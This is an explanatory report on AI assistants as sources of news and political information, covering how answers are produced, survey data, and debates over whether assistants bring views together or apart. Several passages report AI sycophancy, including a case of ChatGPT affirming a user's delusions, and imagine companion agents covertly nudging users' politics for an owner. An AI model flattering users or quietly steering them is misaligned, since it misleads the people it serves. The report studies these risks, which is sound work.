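# AI assistants as go-betweens for news and political information

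## What AI assistants do with the news, and who uses them for it

An AI assistant is a product that answers questions in conversation, usually with the help of a web search. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Each is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. A model that can only continue text makes a poor assistant, so its developer trains it further, often on examples and ratings of good answers. This stage, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves towards users, including how it handles contested political questions.

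People now ask AI assistants about the news, and some assistants have begun to send summaries unprompted. A personal agent is an assistant that stores information about its user and acts for them without being asked. Delegated curation means letting such an agent choose, order or rewrite the news one sees.

There are four main views of how using AI assistants for news will affect politics. The convergence view is that assistants will draw people towards expert opinion and the political centre. The flattery view is that assistants will divide users by telling them what they like to hear. The small-effects view is that assistants will change little, and the control view is that they will do whatever the people who control them want.

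"Divide" here can mean ideological or affective polarization. Ideological polarization is the distance between the two sides' opinions on issues such as taxes or immigration. Affective polarization is dislike of the other side, which researchers often measure as the gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a scale from 0 to 100. People can come to dislike each other more without disagreeing more. Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If about two thirds of people rate the opposing party within 20 points of the average, the standard deviation is roughly 20 points, and an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a shift of about 2 points.

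### The path of a question

When someone types "Will the new immigration bill pass?" into an assistant, the model receives much more text than the question. First comes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the company that runs the service) and which users normally never see. It can set the tone of the answers or the way the model handles disputed political questions, and a change to one sentence of it can reach every user on the same day.

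An assistant's answer can also depend on its memory, which holds facts about the user saved from earlier conversations and, in some products, the old conversations themselves. A user who once mentioned running a fruit farm may get an answer about seasonal work visas, while one who asked last month about a relative's asylum claim may get an answer about asylum. Users shape this step, mostly without meaning to, and the company shapes it through software that determines which facts to keep and when to use them.

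A model's knowledge stops at some date before its release, so an answer about this week's vote depends on retrieval, in which the assistant searches the web and reads pages before answering. Assistants differ in whether they search. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compared five of them, largely from the companies' documentation. ChatGPT searches without prompting when a question concerns something current. Claude's users had to switch search on for each conversation, and Google did not disclose exactly when Gemini searches. If the assistant doesn't search, its answer about the vote is based on old text, even if it sounds current.

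When a search runs, the model usually writes the query, which can repeat the user's wording. Searches for "border security bill" and "immigration crackdown bill" may return different pages even when both phrases refer to the same bill.

The choice of pages involves more parties than any other step. The search engine ranks the pages. Gemini relies on Google, while Grok searches the social network X as well as the web. Vonk found no mention of searching X in the documentation of the other four assistants. Publishers' contracts also matter. In November 2026, Apple announced commercial partnerships that bring reporting from chosen publishers into the answers of Siri AI, the new version of its voice assistant. The first partners include the Associated Press, the BBC, CNN, The Guardian and the conservative channel Newsmax. The announcement gives no rule for choosing between a partner's article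 and anyone else's, so its effect on political answers is hard to guess, but a publisher's business deal can now plausibly affect what a user reads about the bill.

The model then condenses several pages into a few paragraphs, which involves choosing which fact comes first, which objection to leave out, and whether the bill is called a "reform" or a "crackdown". Post-training probably matters most at this stage, though the model is still working from the system prompt and any saved memory about the user as well. It can also introduce errors that appear in none of the pages.

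The citations come last. All five assistants in Vonk's comparison show references, some more prominently than others. Perplexity puts numbered references in the sentence itself, while ChatGPT and Gemini mainly keep theirs behind a "Sources" button under the answer. Readers can use a link to check a claim against the cited page, but the links don't show which pages the assistant read and left out, or never found.

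Older go-betweens also select what people see. A newspaper's editors decide what goes on the front page, a search engine orders its results, and a social feed commonly uses engagement ranking, which puts first the posts that a user is most likely to click, react to or linger over. But everyone who opens an article through one of these reads the same words by the journalist, whereas an assistant writes a new text for each person. This makes an assistant's influence harder to study from outside. A critic can buy a newspaper and count its headlines, but only the user and the company see the assistant's answer. The distinction between assistants and search engines is already becoming less clear, since Google now places AI-written summaries above many of its results.

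### From answering to briefing

For most of their history, AI assistants responded only when prompted. In September 2025, OpenAI gave its Pro subscribers Pulse, a feature that prepares a daily update for them. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) says that ChatGPT did research overnight, using its memory of the user, past chats and feedback, and presented a short set of illustrated cards in the morning. Users could connect their mail and calendar, request topics, and rate cards with a thumbs up or down. Each day's set was finite, which OpenAI contrasted with endless scrolling.

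OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists the signals used to choose topics. They include memories, feedback, connected apps and "News & trends", which covers timely subjects, including some adjacent to what the user has explored before. Whether a briefing mentions an immigration bill therefore depends on the company's software and its record of the user's interests, whereas someone who asks about the bill has chosen the subject themselves.

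The same page announces Pulse's retirement and directs users to scheduled tasks, which can provide a daily briefing based on their interests and past chats. *I asked ChatGPT to brief me every morning* (Schwartz, 2026) describes trying the new version of these tasks in June 2026. Google divides the equivalent between two features. Daily Brief, introduced in Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments*, is an opt-in morning digest of the user's mail and calendar. It also draws on past Gemini chats, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*, but it does not cover world affairs. Users who want a custom briefing can set one up with Gemini's scheduled tasks. These had just become free in the United States when *How to make Gemini brief you every morning for free* (Komando, 2026) explained how to set one up in November.

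Full personal agents arrived in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* presented an agent that works across a person's apps and learns from their conversations. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, noted that it was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after launch, but added that most people still have no idea what to do with such assistants. OpenAI's rival agent, Dots, was at first open only to Pro subscribers. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. The everyday examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are errands: dealing with an internet bill that has gone up, getting a refund on a television and searching for a flat.

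So many people already have tools that can choose their news for them, but the companies sell these tools mostly for other purposes. A user who wants the day's politics in a briefing will often have to ask for it. After that one instruction, the assistant selects the news each morning without any further decision by the user.

### How many people use assistants for news

The best figures on use come from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, which surveyed nearly 100,000 people online in 48 markets in January and February 2026. According to its report *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% name AI as their main source. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Use was unchanged in the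 United Kingdom, at 4%, and in the United States, at 6% (Tobitt, *Publishing trends for 2026*, 2026). By comparison, 54% of respondents get news from social and video platforms and 52% from television.

These numbers look small beside the total number of people who use AI assistants. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. Most of them evidently come for something other than news, or do not think of what they ask as news. The survey also counts only standalone chatbots, so the 10% does not cover reading AI-written summaries at the top of a search page. It took place before Muse and Dots existed.

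Who uses assistants for news matters as much for politics as how many people do. Use is highest in the youngest age group, at 17%, compared with 5% in the oldest. It is also higher among people who already follow the news closely, with 18% of the most intensive news consumers using chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. The Reuters Institute also found above-average use at both political extremes, 16% among people who place themselves very far to the left and 15% among those very far to the right, and attributes this to their greater interest in news. For now, then, assistants mostly reach people who have other sources to check the answers against, which supports the small-effects view. These people are also the most likely to have firm political opinions already.

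The most common use is asking a follow-up question about a story (42% of users), followed by getting the latest news (35%), summarising a story (34%) and judging whether a source is reliable (33%). In that last use, the assistant goes beyond choosing stories and helps users decide whom to believe. Users are more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% compared with 17%). Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether use increases trust or trust leads to use.

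Publishers worry that readers will take a chatbot's answer and never visit the source. Among people who use chatbots for news, Tobitt reports, 42% say they always or often click through to the original story, from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Across all respondents in the survey's 27 markets, the share is only 4%, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. That 4% is low partly because nine in ten respondents do not use chatbots for news. These figures are self-reported, and actual clicking may well be rarer, but the survey does not support the belief that hardly any users look at the sources. Chatbot users were also more likely than search or social media users to give checking the news as a reason for clicking.

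### What people ask about politics

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, studied what people typed in 4.3 million conversations from three public collections dating from 2023 to 2025. Unlike a survey, this method doesn't depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Zu used two language models to label the user messages that dealt with public power or government, under a definition broad enough to include a question about a benefits form.

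Politics came up in 3.9% of the conversations. The share was 3.3% in the largest collection, WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations published, and 18.7% in a much smaller collection of conversations that users had chosen to share by link. None of the three collections is a representative sample. The true share for these collections is probably below 3.9%, because the model that labelled the messages marked too many as political. When people checked 3,000 messages by hand, they judged that nearly a quarter of those the model had marked as political were not. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to company figures that Zu cites, so even if only one in a hundred touched on politics, that would be 180 million a week.

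Most of these exchanges were practical. Of the political messages, 64.7% were requests for information or an explanation, 13.0% were requests for help with writing, and 11.8% were requests to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Opinion and argument made up 9.4%. Elections and voting accounted for under 5% of the political conversations in WildChat, while policy and government services accounted for nearly 19% each. A question about how a tax credit works gives an assistant little to flatter, so these figures count somewhat against the flattery view as a description of everyday use. They are more compatible with the convergence view, because an assistant asked for an explanation can respond with expert opinion, though it may not.

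A big event can change how much people talk about politics with AI assistants, and how they talk about it. Zu fitted one trend line to WildChat conversations from before the Associated Press called the US presidential election for Donald Trump on 6 November 2024 and another to those after it, then measured the jump between the two lines. Among American users, the share of conversations that touched on politics rose by 3.9 percentage points. Within those political conversations, the share in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. People outside the United States also talked more about politics, but showed no clear rise in opinion or emotion, so a fault in the data or a worldwide burst of news is unlikely to explain the American results. The American rise in opinion was just as large in political conversations about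 subjects other than the election. A cut-off set six hours earlier also gives a positive result, so the change can be linked to election night as a whole but not to the exact moment of the call.

Among users who took a position, hostility rose by 0.55 on a scale from 0 (calm) to 3 (hostile), and their positions became more extreme. Across the collections, the correlation between extremity and emotional intensity was only about 0.2, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together, so the distinction between ideological and affective polarization also holds in private conversations with an assistant. Zu classified only the users' side of the conversation, so the study cannot show whether the replies made users calmer or more hostile. It does show that more people come to the assistant with a side already chosen in the days after a result, which is when the flattery view would be most relevant.

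## The arguments that assistants will bring political views closer or push them apart

After an election, a user who has taken a side may ask an assistant whether the count was fair. People who hold the convergence view expect the reply to draw the user towards what election experts believe more often than it confirms what the user already suspects, and people who hold the flattery view expect the opposite. Both groups argue from the history of social media but disagree about whether assistants will repeat it.

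### The case for convergence

The philosopher Dan Williams set out the convergence view in his essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (3 March 2026). Williams argues that social media moved power from experts and established gatekeepers to the masses, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes this passage with some sympathy. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to Williams's essay.

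Williams thinks social media exposed voters to popular ideas that elites had kept at the margins, including conspiracy theories and quack science, and made it easier to organise around them, but did not brainwash people with fake news. If exposure mattered that much, a technology that shows the same voters expert opinion could have the opposite effect. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Williams compares assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too large for anyone to know at first hand, and wanted expert bodies to gather the facts and explain them to citizens.

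Part of Williams's argument is that AI companies have a commercial reason to avoid partisan or false answers. They hope to make their money by selling expert-level intelligence, and such answers would make the product worse and bring legal trouble. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) gives the example of a law firm, which will not pay for a model that gets case law wrong. A social platform, by contrast, loses nothing when a flat-Earth video draws a bigger audience than a lecture on astrophysics. Hanania (2026) adds that few people choose products for political reasons. A right-wing alternative to Amazon found almost no customers, and the $500 "Freedom Phone" that conservative influencers promoted in 2021 turned out to be a rebranded Chinese phone that normally cost $119. Hanania expects people to choose assistants for their usefulness too.

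Assistants need to be accurate for use at work, which limits the factual errors they can make but has much less influence on what they mention first or leave out. An assistant could summarise case law perfectly for a law firm and still begin an answer about immigration with the user's favourite argument, without the firm noticing.

Williams's other main reason is that assistants are patient. A parent who worries about vaccines can put every doubt to an assistant and get a polite answer to each. Doctors rarely have the time, and some are condescending. Vox points out that admitting a mistake to another person can feel like a loss of status, especially with others watching, whereas a conversation with an assistant is usually private. Hanania makes the related point that conspiracy theorists often know far more details of their subject than the people who try to correct them, so a human fact-checker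 would need days to catch up.

Williams builds on *Pro-social media*, an earlier post by the journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews divides communication technologies into those that push people's pictures of reality apart, such as the printing press and social media, and those that pull them together. The best example of the second kind is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. With so few competitors, no network gained much by being different, and all three relied on official sources. Matthews thinks assistants resemble those networks because developers train them on very similar text, and because assistants treat everyone much the same until a user gives them context.

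Matthews's main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car. Musk said she had tried to run people over. When users of X asked Grok about video of the shooting, it contradicted Musk, and Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

The economist Thomas Renault and co-authors collected 1,671,841 fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. According to Vox, the two assistants agreed in a majority of cases and differed strongly in only a small fraction. Both Vox and Hanania stress that Grok rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats, although Musk wanted an "anti-woke" model. Grok also agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, but only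 through the developer interface, which is not the version X users were asking. Agreement about facts may also do little to reduce ideological polarization, because two people can accept the same account of a video and still want opposite immigration policies.

Page (2026) is hopeful about AI but argues in *Power to the laypeople!* that easier access to knowledge will weaken experts' hold over the public. Page's example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 and treated his being a scientist as enough of an answer to critics. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) extends the argument to politicians, since citizens could use AI agents to compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with the politician's earlier statements. Page's argument about experts conflicts with Williams less than it seems to, because assistants could spread the consensus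 of a field while making it harder for any one expert to demand to be believed.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulated conversations

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, tried to measure the effect in an article of 28 March 2026, using data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. According to Hvylya's description of the design, he took 61 topics from the survey and had each assistant discuss each topic several times with simulated users, which were themselves language models. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched simulated users to assistants using YouGov data on which assistants each party's supporters prefer.

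Burn-Murdoch found that every assistant nudged users away from the extremes. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, which moved most people to the right but conservative hardliners towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek all nudged users towards the centre-left by similar amounts. The pattern held, on average, even when the assistants knew the user's political leanings. The assistants also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the population as a whole.

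One objection is that the users were simulated. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, wrote in UnHerd (2026) that nobody knows whether a model's output in such a conversation reflects anything like a change of belief, and that models tend to seek agreement anyway. Rosen-Birch also wrote that Burn-Murdoch calculated the nudge by averaging the simulated user's opening position, weighted at 80%, with the assistant's reply, weighted at 20%. If that description is right, Burn-Murdoch assumed that users would move towards the assistant rather than observing them do so, which is a more serious problem than using simulated users.

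The 20% came from a persuasion study published in *Science*, but Rosen-Birch objects that the models in that study were told to persuade people, unlike an ordinary assistant. Real users might therefore move much less. A smaller weight would shrink the nudge without reversing it, because the direction depends only on where the assistants' answers fall.

Rosen-Birch complains that the analysis ignores sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or balance. This complaint is less convincing, because the simulated users with personas were there partly to test for sycophancy. But a persona that lasts for one conversation is a weak substitute for an assistant's memory of a real person. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), from a research centre at Princeton University, notes that audits of political answers typically leave out how chatbots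 personalise them based on earlier conversations.

Another criticism concerns the political scale in Burn-Murdoch's charts. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, observes that the charts put most Americans left of centre, with many at the far-left end. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger concluded that the survey questions exaggerated the differences between the parties' voters, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of what the charts show as movement away from the extreme left was ordinary Democrats moving to the right.

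Burn-Murdoch's results still give the convergence view some support. They suggest that several competing assistants, including one owned by a committed partisan, mostly give answers between the political extremes. But they provide almost no evidence about how far real people's views would move toward those answers.

### The case for flattery

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel reply to the Financial Times article and to the wider hope behind it. Both are at Northwestern University and have spent years studying what polarizes Americans. They begin their argument in 2009, when Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one that ranked posts by popularity. Twitter and YouTube made similar changes. These companies made their money from advertising, so they wanted people to stay longer, and posts about moral outrage and conflict between groups kept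 people there. Users whose angry posts received likes learned to write more of them. Extreme voices filled the feeds, and Americans came to think their fellow citizens were more hostile than they really were.

No company in this story set out to divide anyone. Brady and Finkel expect the same to happen with assistants, some of which now carry advertising. OpenAI has promised that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but Brady and Finkel think this misses the point. "Nobody decides to make the product more polarizing," they write. They worry that a company that depends on users' attention will make many small design decisions that keep people coming back, and people rarely return to a product because it told them they were wrong.

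Brady and Finkel say that assistants already agree with their users too readily and that advertising would encourage this. They predict that a user with a political grievance would then spend long sessions having it confirmed and grow more certain that the other side is stupid or wicked. This prediction concerns affective polarization more than opinions on policy. Brady and Finkel also think that assistants could be more powerful than a feed, because assistants speak in the first person, adapt to each reaction and are trusted more.

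Brady and Finkel accept that, in experiments, chatbots have weakened belief in conspiracy theories and softened partisan attitudes. But researchers built those chatbots to challenge people with evidence, and a company that wanted to maximise engagement would do the opposite. This is a good reason not to treat the experiments as a forecast, but it does not apply to the replies that Renault and co-authors studied. Those came from ordinary commercial assistants, and Vox reports that they moved users towards the assistants' conclusions.

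The comparison with social media only partly holds. A feed divides people partly by choosing among millions of posts and partly by rewarding users in public for their anger. An assistant in a private conversation has no stock of angry posts to choose from and no audience to give likes. Brady and Finkel answer that the business model matters, not the technology, but in a conversation the business model could divide people mainly by leading the assistant to agree with them. A personal agent is closer to a feed. If it picks ten stories every morning and learns from the user's ratings, it can learn to pick the ones that make the other party look bad.

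Memory also strengthens the flattery view. Matthews expects convergence because most people give an assistant little context, and only heavy users write elaborate instructions for it. But an assistant that stores facts from past conversations gathers that context without any effort by the user. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) warns that this memory could leave users "insulated from the truth" when they turn to a chatbot to find it. Matthews considers sycophancy the strongest reason to doubt the convergence theory, but guesses that its dangerous forms affect only a minority of users after very long exchanges. Vox describes one such case, in which a man pressed paranoid delusions on ChatGPT for months until it began to affirm them. Matthews also guesses that the fear of large payouts will push companies to reduce sycophancy.

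Williams also concedes that sycophancy and personalisation introduce biases, but thinks assistants will still be more reliable than most of the sources people actually use. That is a fair standard, though the benefit depends on what the assistant replaces. A somewhat flattering assistant may leave someone better informed if it replaces a partisan podcast, but perhaps not if it replaces a good newspaper.

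Much of this dispute depends on who pays for the assistants. Companies that sell mainly to law firms and banks have a reason to keep their models accurate. Vox raises the possibility that a company that loses this market could decide to rely on consumers' attention instead, and imagines it making its model as sycophantic as possible. Some assistants could then bring political views closer while others push them apart.

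### When agreement is a loss

Some critics accept that assistants will bring opinions closer together but think this is bad. Matthews cites a case from television as a warning. In 1961 CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the American South. A few years later the same opinions were acceptable on air. Viewers in 1961 shared a picture of reality that left out a view most people now think was right.

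From Arse to Elbow similarly argues that some of today's fringe opinions will turn out to be correct, because expert opinion is sometimes wrong or incomplete, and that an assistant that repeats conventional wisdom will make them even less visible. It reads Burn-Murdoch's results as showing the marginalisation of unorthodox views more than people coming together. Vox adds that convergence could make experts' honest mistakes harder to notice and correct. *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, a post on the philosophers' blog Justice Everywhere, counts a decline in challenges to orthodox views as a harm even when those views are true.

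*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) describes minority ways of thinking as "not censored but absorbed". They are present in the text a model learns from, but the model's answers give them a lower place. The law has traditionally protected a variety of viewpoints by protecting speech and regulating the media. The American fairness doctrine, for example, required broadcasters to present contrasting views. These protections assume that different ideas already exist and only need a way to reach the public, so they may not help much if people form their ideas with the same few models. *Homogenizing Effect of LLMs on Cognitive Diversity* (2025), a review of research in linguistics, psychology and computer science, reaches a similar conclusion about styles of reasoning. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) discusses the risk as "knowledge collapse".

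Williams hopes that commercial demand for accuracy will keep assistants close to expert opinion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), by contrast, warns that too much pressure for accuracy, including from regulators, may steer models towards a single answer where several are reasonable, and so suppress dissent.

Assistants may also converge on something other than expert opinion. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports a test in which six chatbots judged two versions of the same policy trade-offs. They backed a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as already in place, and about 34% of the time when the question presented it as new. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias of this kind. Expertise cannot justify a difference that comes only from the wording. A preference for existing policies would work against reformers on both the left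 and the right, so a left-right scale would not reveal it.

How much this objection matters depends on what people ask. An assistant will usually explain a minority view to a user who asks about it, but they have to know it exists.

### A small model of the dispute

The simple arithmetic model below shows where the two views differ. It is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented.

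Suppose that political opinions lie on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). After a conversation, a user at x moves a fraction a of the way towards the assistant's answer. The answer lies at m + b(x − m), where m is the assistant's own starting point and b is how far the answer shifts towards the user. If b is 0, everyone gets the same answer. If b is 1, users hear their own opinion repeated, and if b is more than 1, the answer is more extreme than the user's opinion.

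The user's new position is x + a[m + b(x − m) − x]. Subtracting m from this gives (x − m)(1 − a(1 − b)), so each conversation multiplies the user's distance from m by 1 − a(1 − b). The table applies this to two camps that start 40 points apart, at 30 and 70, with m at 50 and a at 0.1.

| Bend towards the user (b) | Answers the camps receive | Camps afterwards | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 32 and 68 | 36 |
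| 0.2 | 46 and 54 | 31.6 and 68.4 | 36.8 |
| 1 | 30 and 70 | 30 and 70 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 20 and 80 | 29 and 71 | 42 |

The gap narrows when b is below 1 and widens when b is above 1. An assistant can therefore flatter its users a good deal and still bring them closer together, since even at b = 0.8 the gap falls to 39.2. Showing that assistants bend towards their users is not enough to establish the flattery view, at least for opinions on issues. Assistants would also have to take more extreme positions than their users, or people would have to move away from answers they dislike.

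Brady and Finkel could reply that the model leaves out affective polarization, which worries them most. At b = 1 nobody's opinion changes, but hearing it confirmed every day could still make people surer of it and more contemptuous of those who disagree. The model also treats m only as a position, so the camps draw closer in the same way whether m is the truth or a mistake. Those who see convergence as a loss worry that people will come to share a mistake.

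Small effects could add up if they last. After ten conversations, the gap would be 17.4 points with b at 0.2 and 65.2 points with b at 1.5. Real users may well forget most of what changed their views, and they also talk to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* examines one way AI enters those exchanges, by rewriting people's posts before others read them.

The camps can also move apart without any flattery if they use different assistants. Suppose the users at 30 have an assistant that always answers 35, and the users at 70 have one that always answers 80. If a is again 0.1, the camps move to 30.5 and 71, and the gap between them grows from 40 to 40.5 points. It widens because the two answers are 45 points apart, further than the camps were.

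Burn-Murdoch's assistants were closer together than that, with Grok on the centre-right and the others on the centre-left. If their answers were at 60 and 40, and each camp used the assistant nearer to its own side, hardliners at 30 and 70 would move closer together, to 31 and 69, while moderates at 45 and 55 would move slightly further apart, to 44.5 and 55.5. This fits Burn-Murdoch's finding that Grok pushed most people to the right while GPT pushed most people to the left.

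## The arguments that little will change and that control of the agent decides

The arithmetic above assumed that each conversation moves a user a tenth of the way towards the assistant's answer. People who hold the small-effects view think a tenth is far too high for lasting changes of political opinion, and they expect most people to have few such conversations. People who hold the control view care more about what the assistant's answer is to begin with and who can change it.

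### Why little might change

Simon and Altay (2025) make the small-effects argument in full in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They wrote it after the national elections of 2023 and 2024, in which the predicted AI disasters did not happen.

Those who expect little to change first argue that most people have limited interest in politics and rely on a few sources they trust. A message that nobody sees has no effect, however persuasive it is. Even if an assistant can explain an immigration bill superbly, that makes no difference to a user who only asks it about recipes.

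Even messages that people do see rarely change their votes. The 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion, but Simon and Altay cite Kalla and Broockman's (2017) analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

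These are strong results about advertising, but weaker evidence about assistants. Each ad was one message among many, while an assistant that someone consults about most political stories is more like their newspaper. Removing all political ads also cannot show what would happen if people heard from only one side.

Simon and Altay also point out that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but hardly affect how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. This supports the earlier doubt about the convergence view, which was that agreement on facts may do little to reduce polarization.

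People also tend to choose sources that agree with them, a habit called selective exposure. Conspiracy theorists widely distrust Wikipedia because they think it is politically biased, and Simon and Altay expect them to treat language models the same way. If so, the users an assistant contradicts most often would be the first to stop using it.

Simon and Altay compare AI agents to romantic partners, who are among the people we trust most. There is little evidence that people change their politics to match a partner's. Couples mostly agree because people choose partners who already share their views. Simon and Altay question why an AI agent would have more influence than a partner, and suggest that it would more likely match its user's views. They accept that this could reinforce those views, but note that friends and partners already do the same. The comparison works well for AI companions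 but less well for assistants that people use to look up information, since people don't usually choose a partner for their expertise.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, posted in May on the American Political Science Association's preprint site. They expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than it transforms them. They think most people will still follow little political news, and that it will still be difficult to change public opinion lastingly and on a large scale.

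But they make an exception for governments that control the development of AI, which could build their preferred narratives into the models. This exception fits the rest of their argument, because selective exposure protects people from a source they distrust only if they can find another one, and a government that controls the models may also control the alternatives. Such a government also would not need to attract an audience for its propaganda, because people would encounter its version of events while asking about something else.

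### The reply that assistants can answer back

The main reply to the small-effects view is that older media could not respond to a person's own objections. Someone who watches an ad about immigration and thinks "but those figures leave out seasonal workers" gets no answer. An assistant can answer that objection and any that follow, so the small effects found over decades of one-way messages may be a poor guide to how much an assistant can persuade.

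Simon and Altay accept part of this. They cite experiments in which conversations with language models weakened belief in conspiracy theories, eased worries about the HPV vaccine and reduced prejudice towards undocumented immigrants. Early evidence suggests the models succeeded by giving facts and counterarguments that addressed what each person had said. But the researchers paid participants, and it is unclear whether people would have the same conversations unpaid. Simon and Altay add that the models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, and that getting people to talk to a model costs more than ordinary campaigning.

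The reply therefore weakens the comparison with advertising but does not solve the problem of attention. Personal agents might solve it, since a daily briefing can show political news to someone who would never have asked for it. But a briefing is again a one-way message unless the user asks a follow-up question, and people who get political news only through a briefing are probably the least likely to argue with it.

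Simon and Altay also concede that people change their beliefs quickly when sources they trust all agree, as they did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This supports the convergence view. Only 27% of people in a 2024 survey trusted generative AI for news and political information, but Simon and Altay expect that trust to grow as the models become more accurate.

They also admit that AI companies might steer their models to please politicians or for political reasons of their own, but they think that "all but the subtlest attempts" would be noticed and cause a backlash. This is less reassuring for assistants than for newspapers, because outsiders cannot see most of an assistant's answers.

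### Attention guardians

*Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) presents both a hopeful version of the control view and a warning version. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, imagines a right-wing billionaire buying the company that runs people's AI companions. The billionaire then has the companions quietly nudge users, who have trusted them for years, towards conservative views.

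Lazar's hopeful proposal is the "attention guardian", an agent that filters and ranks online content for one person. It would differ from a social feed in how it learns. A feed's software infers what a post is like mainly from who clicked on it, paused over it or replied to it, then compares the user's behaviour with other people's to predict what will hold the user's attention. This requires constantly recording what huge numbers of people do, so only the big platforms can do it well.

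A language model can judge a post by reading it, and can find out what users value by asking them. Someone who clicks on every furious post about immigration might say, if asked, that they would like to see fewer. A guardian could follow that wish instead of the clicks that engagement ranking responds to. No platform would have to run the guardian, and it would not need the shallow records of millions of people's behavior that engagement ranking uses. But it would need a detailed record of its own user.

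Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents...*, write that such a system needs a plain-language description of the user's preferences that the user can read and correct, a record of what the user has already seen, a way to find new items, and a model that uses all this to rank them. For example, the description might include "one immigration story a day, with the best argument from each side". If the record shows three stories about the border this week, the agent could look for one about work visas instead. The user could ask why it chose that story and change the description if the reason was bad.

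### Platform agents and agent advocates

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) doubt that the market will produce such agents by itself. They distinguish an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user, as a lawyer does for a client, from a "platform agent", which a company controls and designs to serve the company's interests. A platform agent is more like a matchmaker who deals with both sides and takes a cut.

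They give several reasons to expect platform agents. The big platforms already have the users, and their records of how those users work help them build better agents. The platforms have spent billions on AI and want a return, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Many people will also find it convenient to use an agent from a company they know. Newer companies such as OpenAI and xAI do not change this much, in their view, because these companies hope to become platforms themselves.

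For news, the main worry is how much one agent would control. People now get their news from several places, so they see some variety even if each place is biased. An agent that browsed the web for them would decide both what they see and how it is worded. Kapoor and colleagues add that it could know users about as well as a close friend does, and could influence them by approving or disapproving of their opinions. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that better technology will not fix this, because if a company trains a model to increase revenue, a more capable model will just be better at doing that.

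The products launched since then fit the prediction about ownership. Muse belongs to Meta, which already runs some of the world's largest social networks, and Dots belongs to OpenAI. This does not show that either agent works against its users, and a company may lose users if its agent does.

### What an agent would need to serve its user

Kapoor and colleagues think an advocate should not depend on a model that another company can change or withdraw. They favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and want governments to fund public models and affordable computing power. Users who download a model can control whether it changes later, but the developer has already shaped its political answers in post-training.

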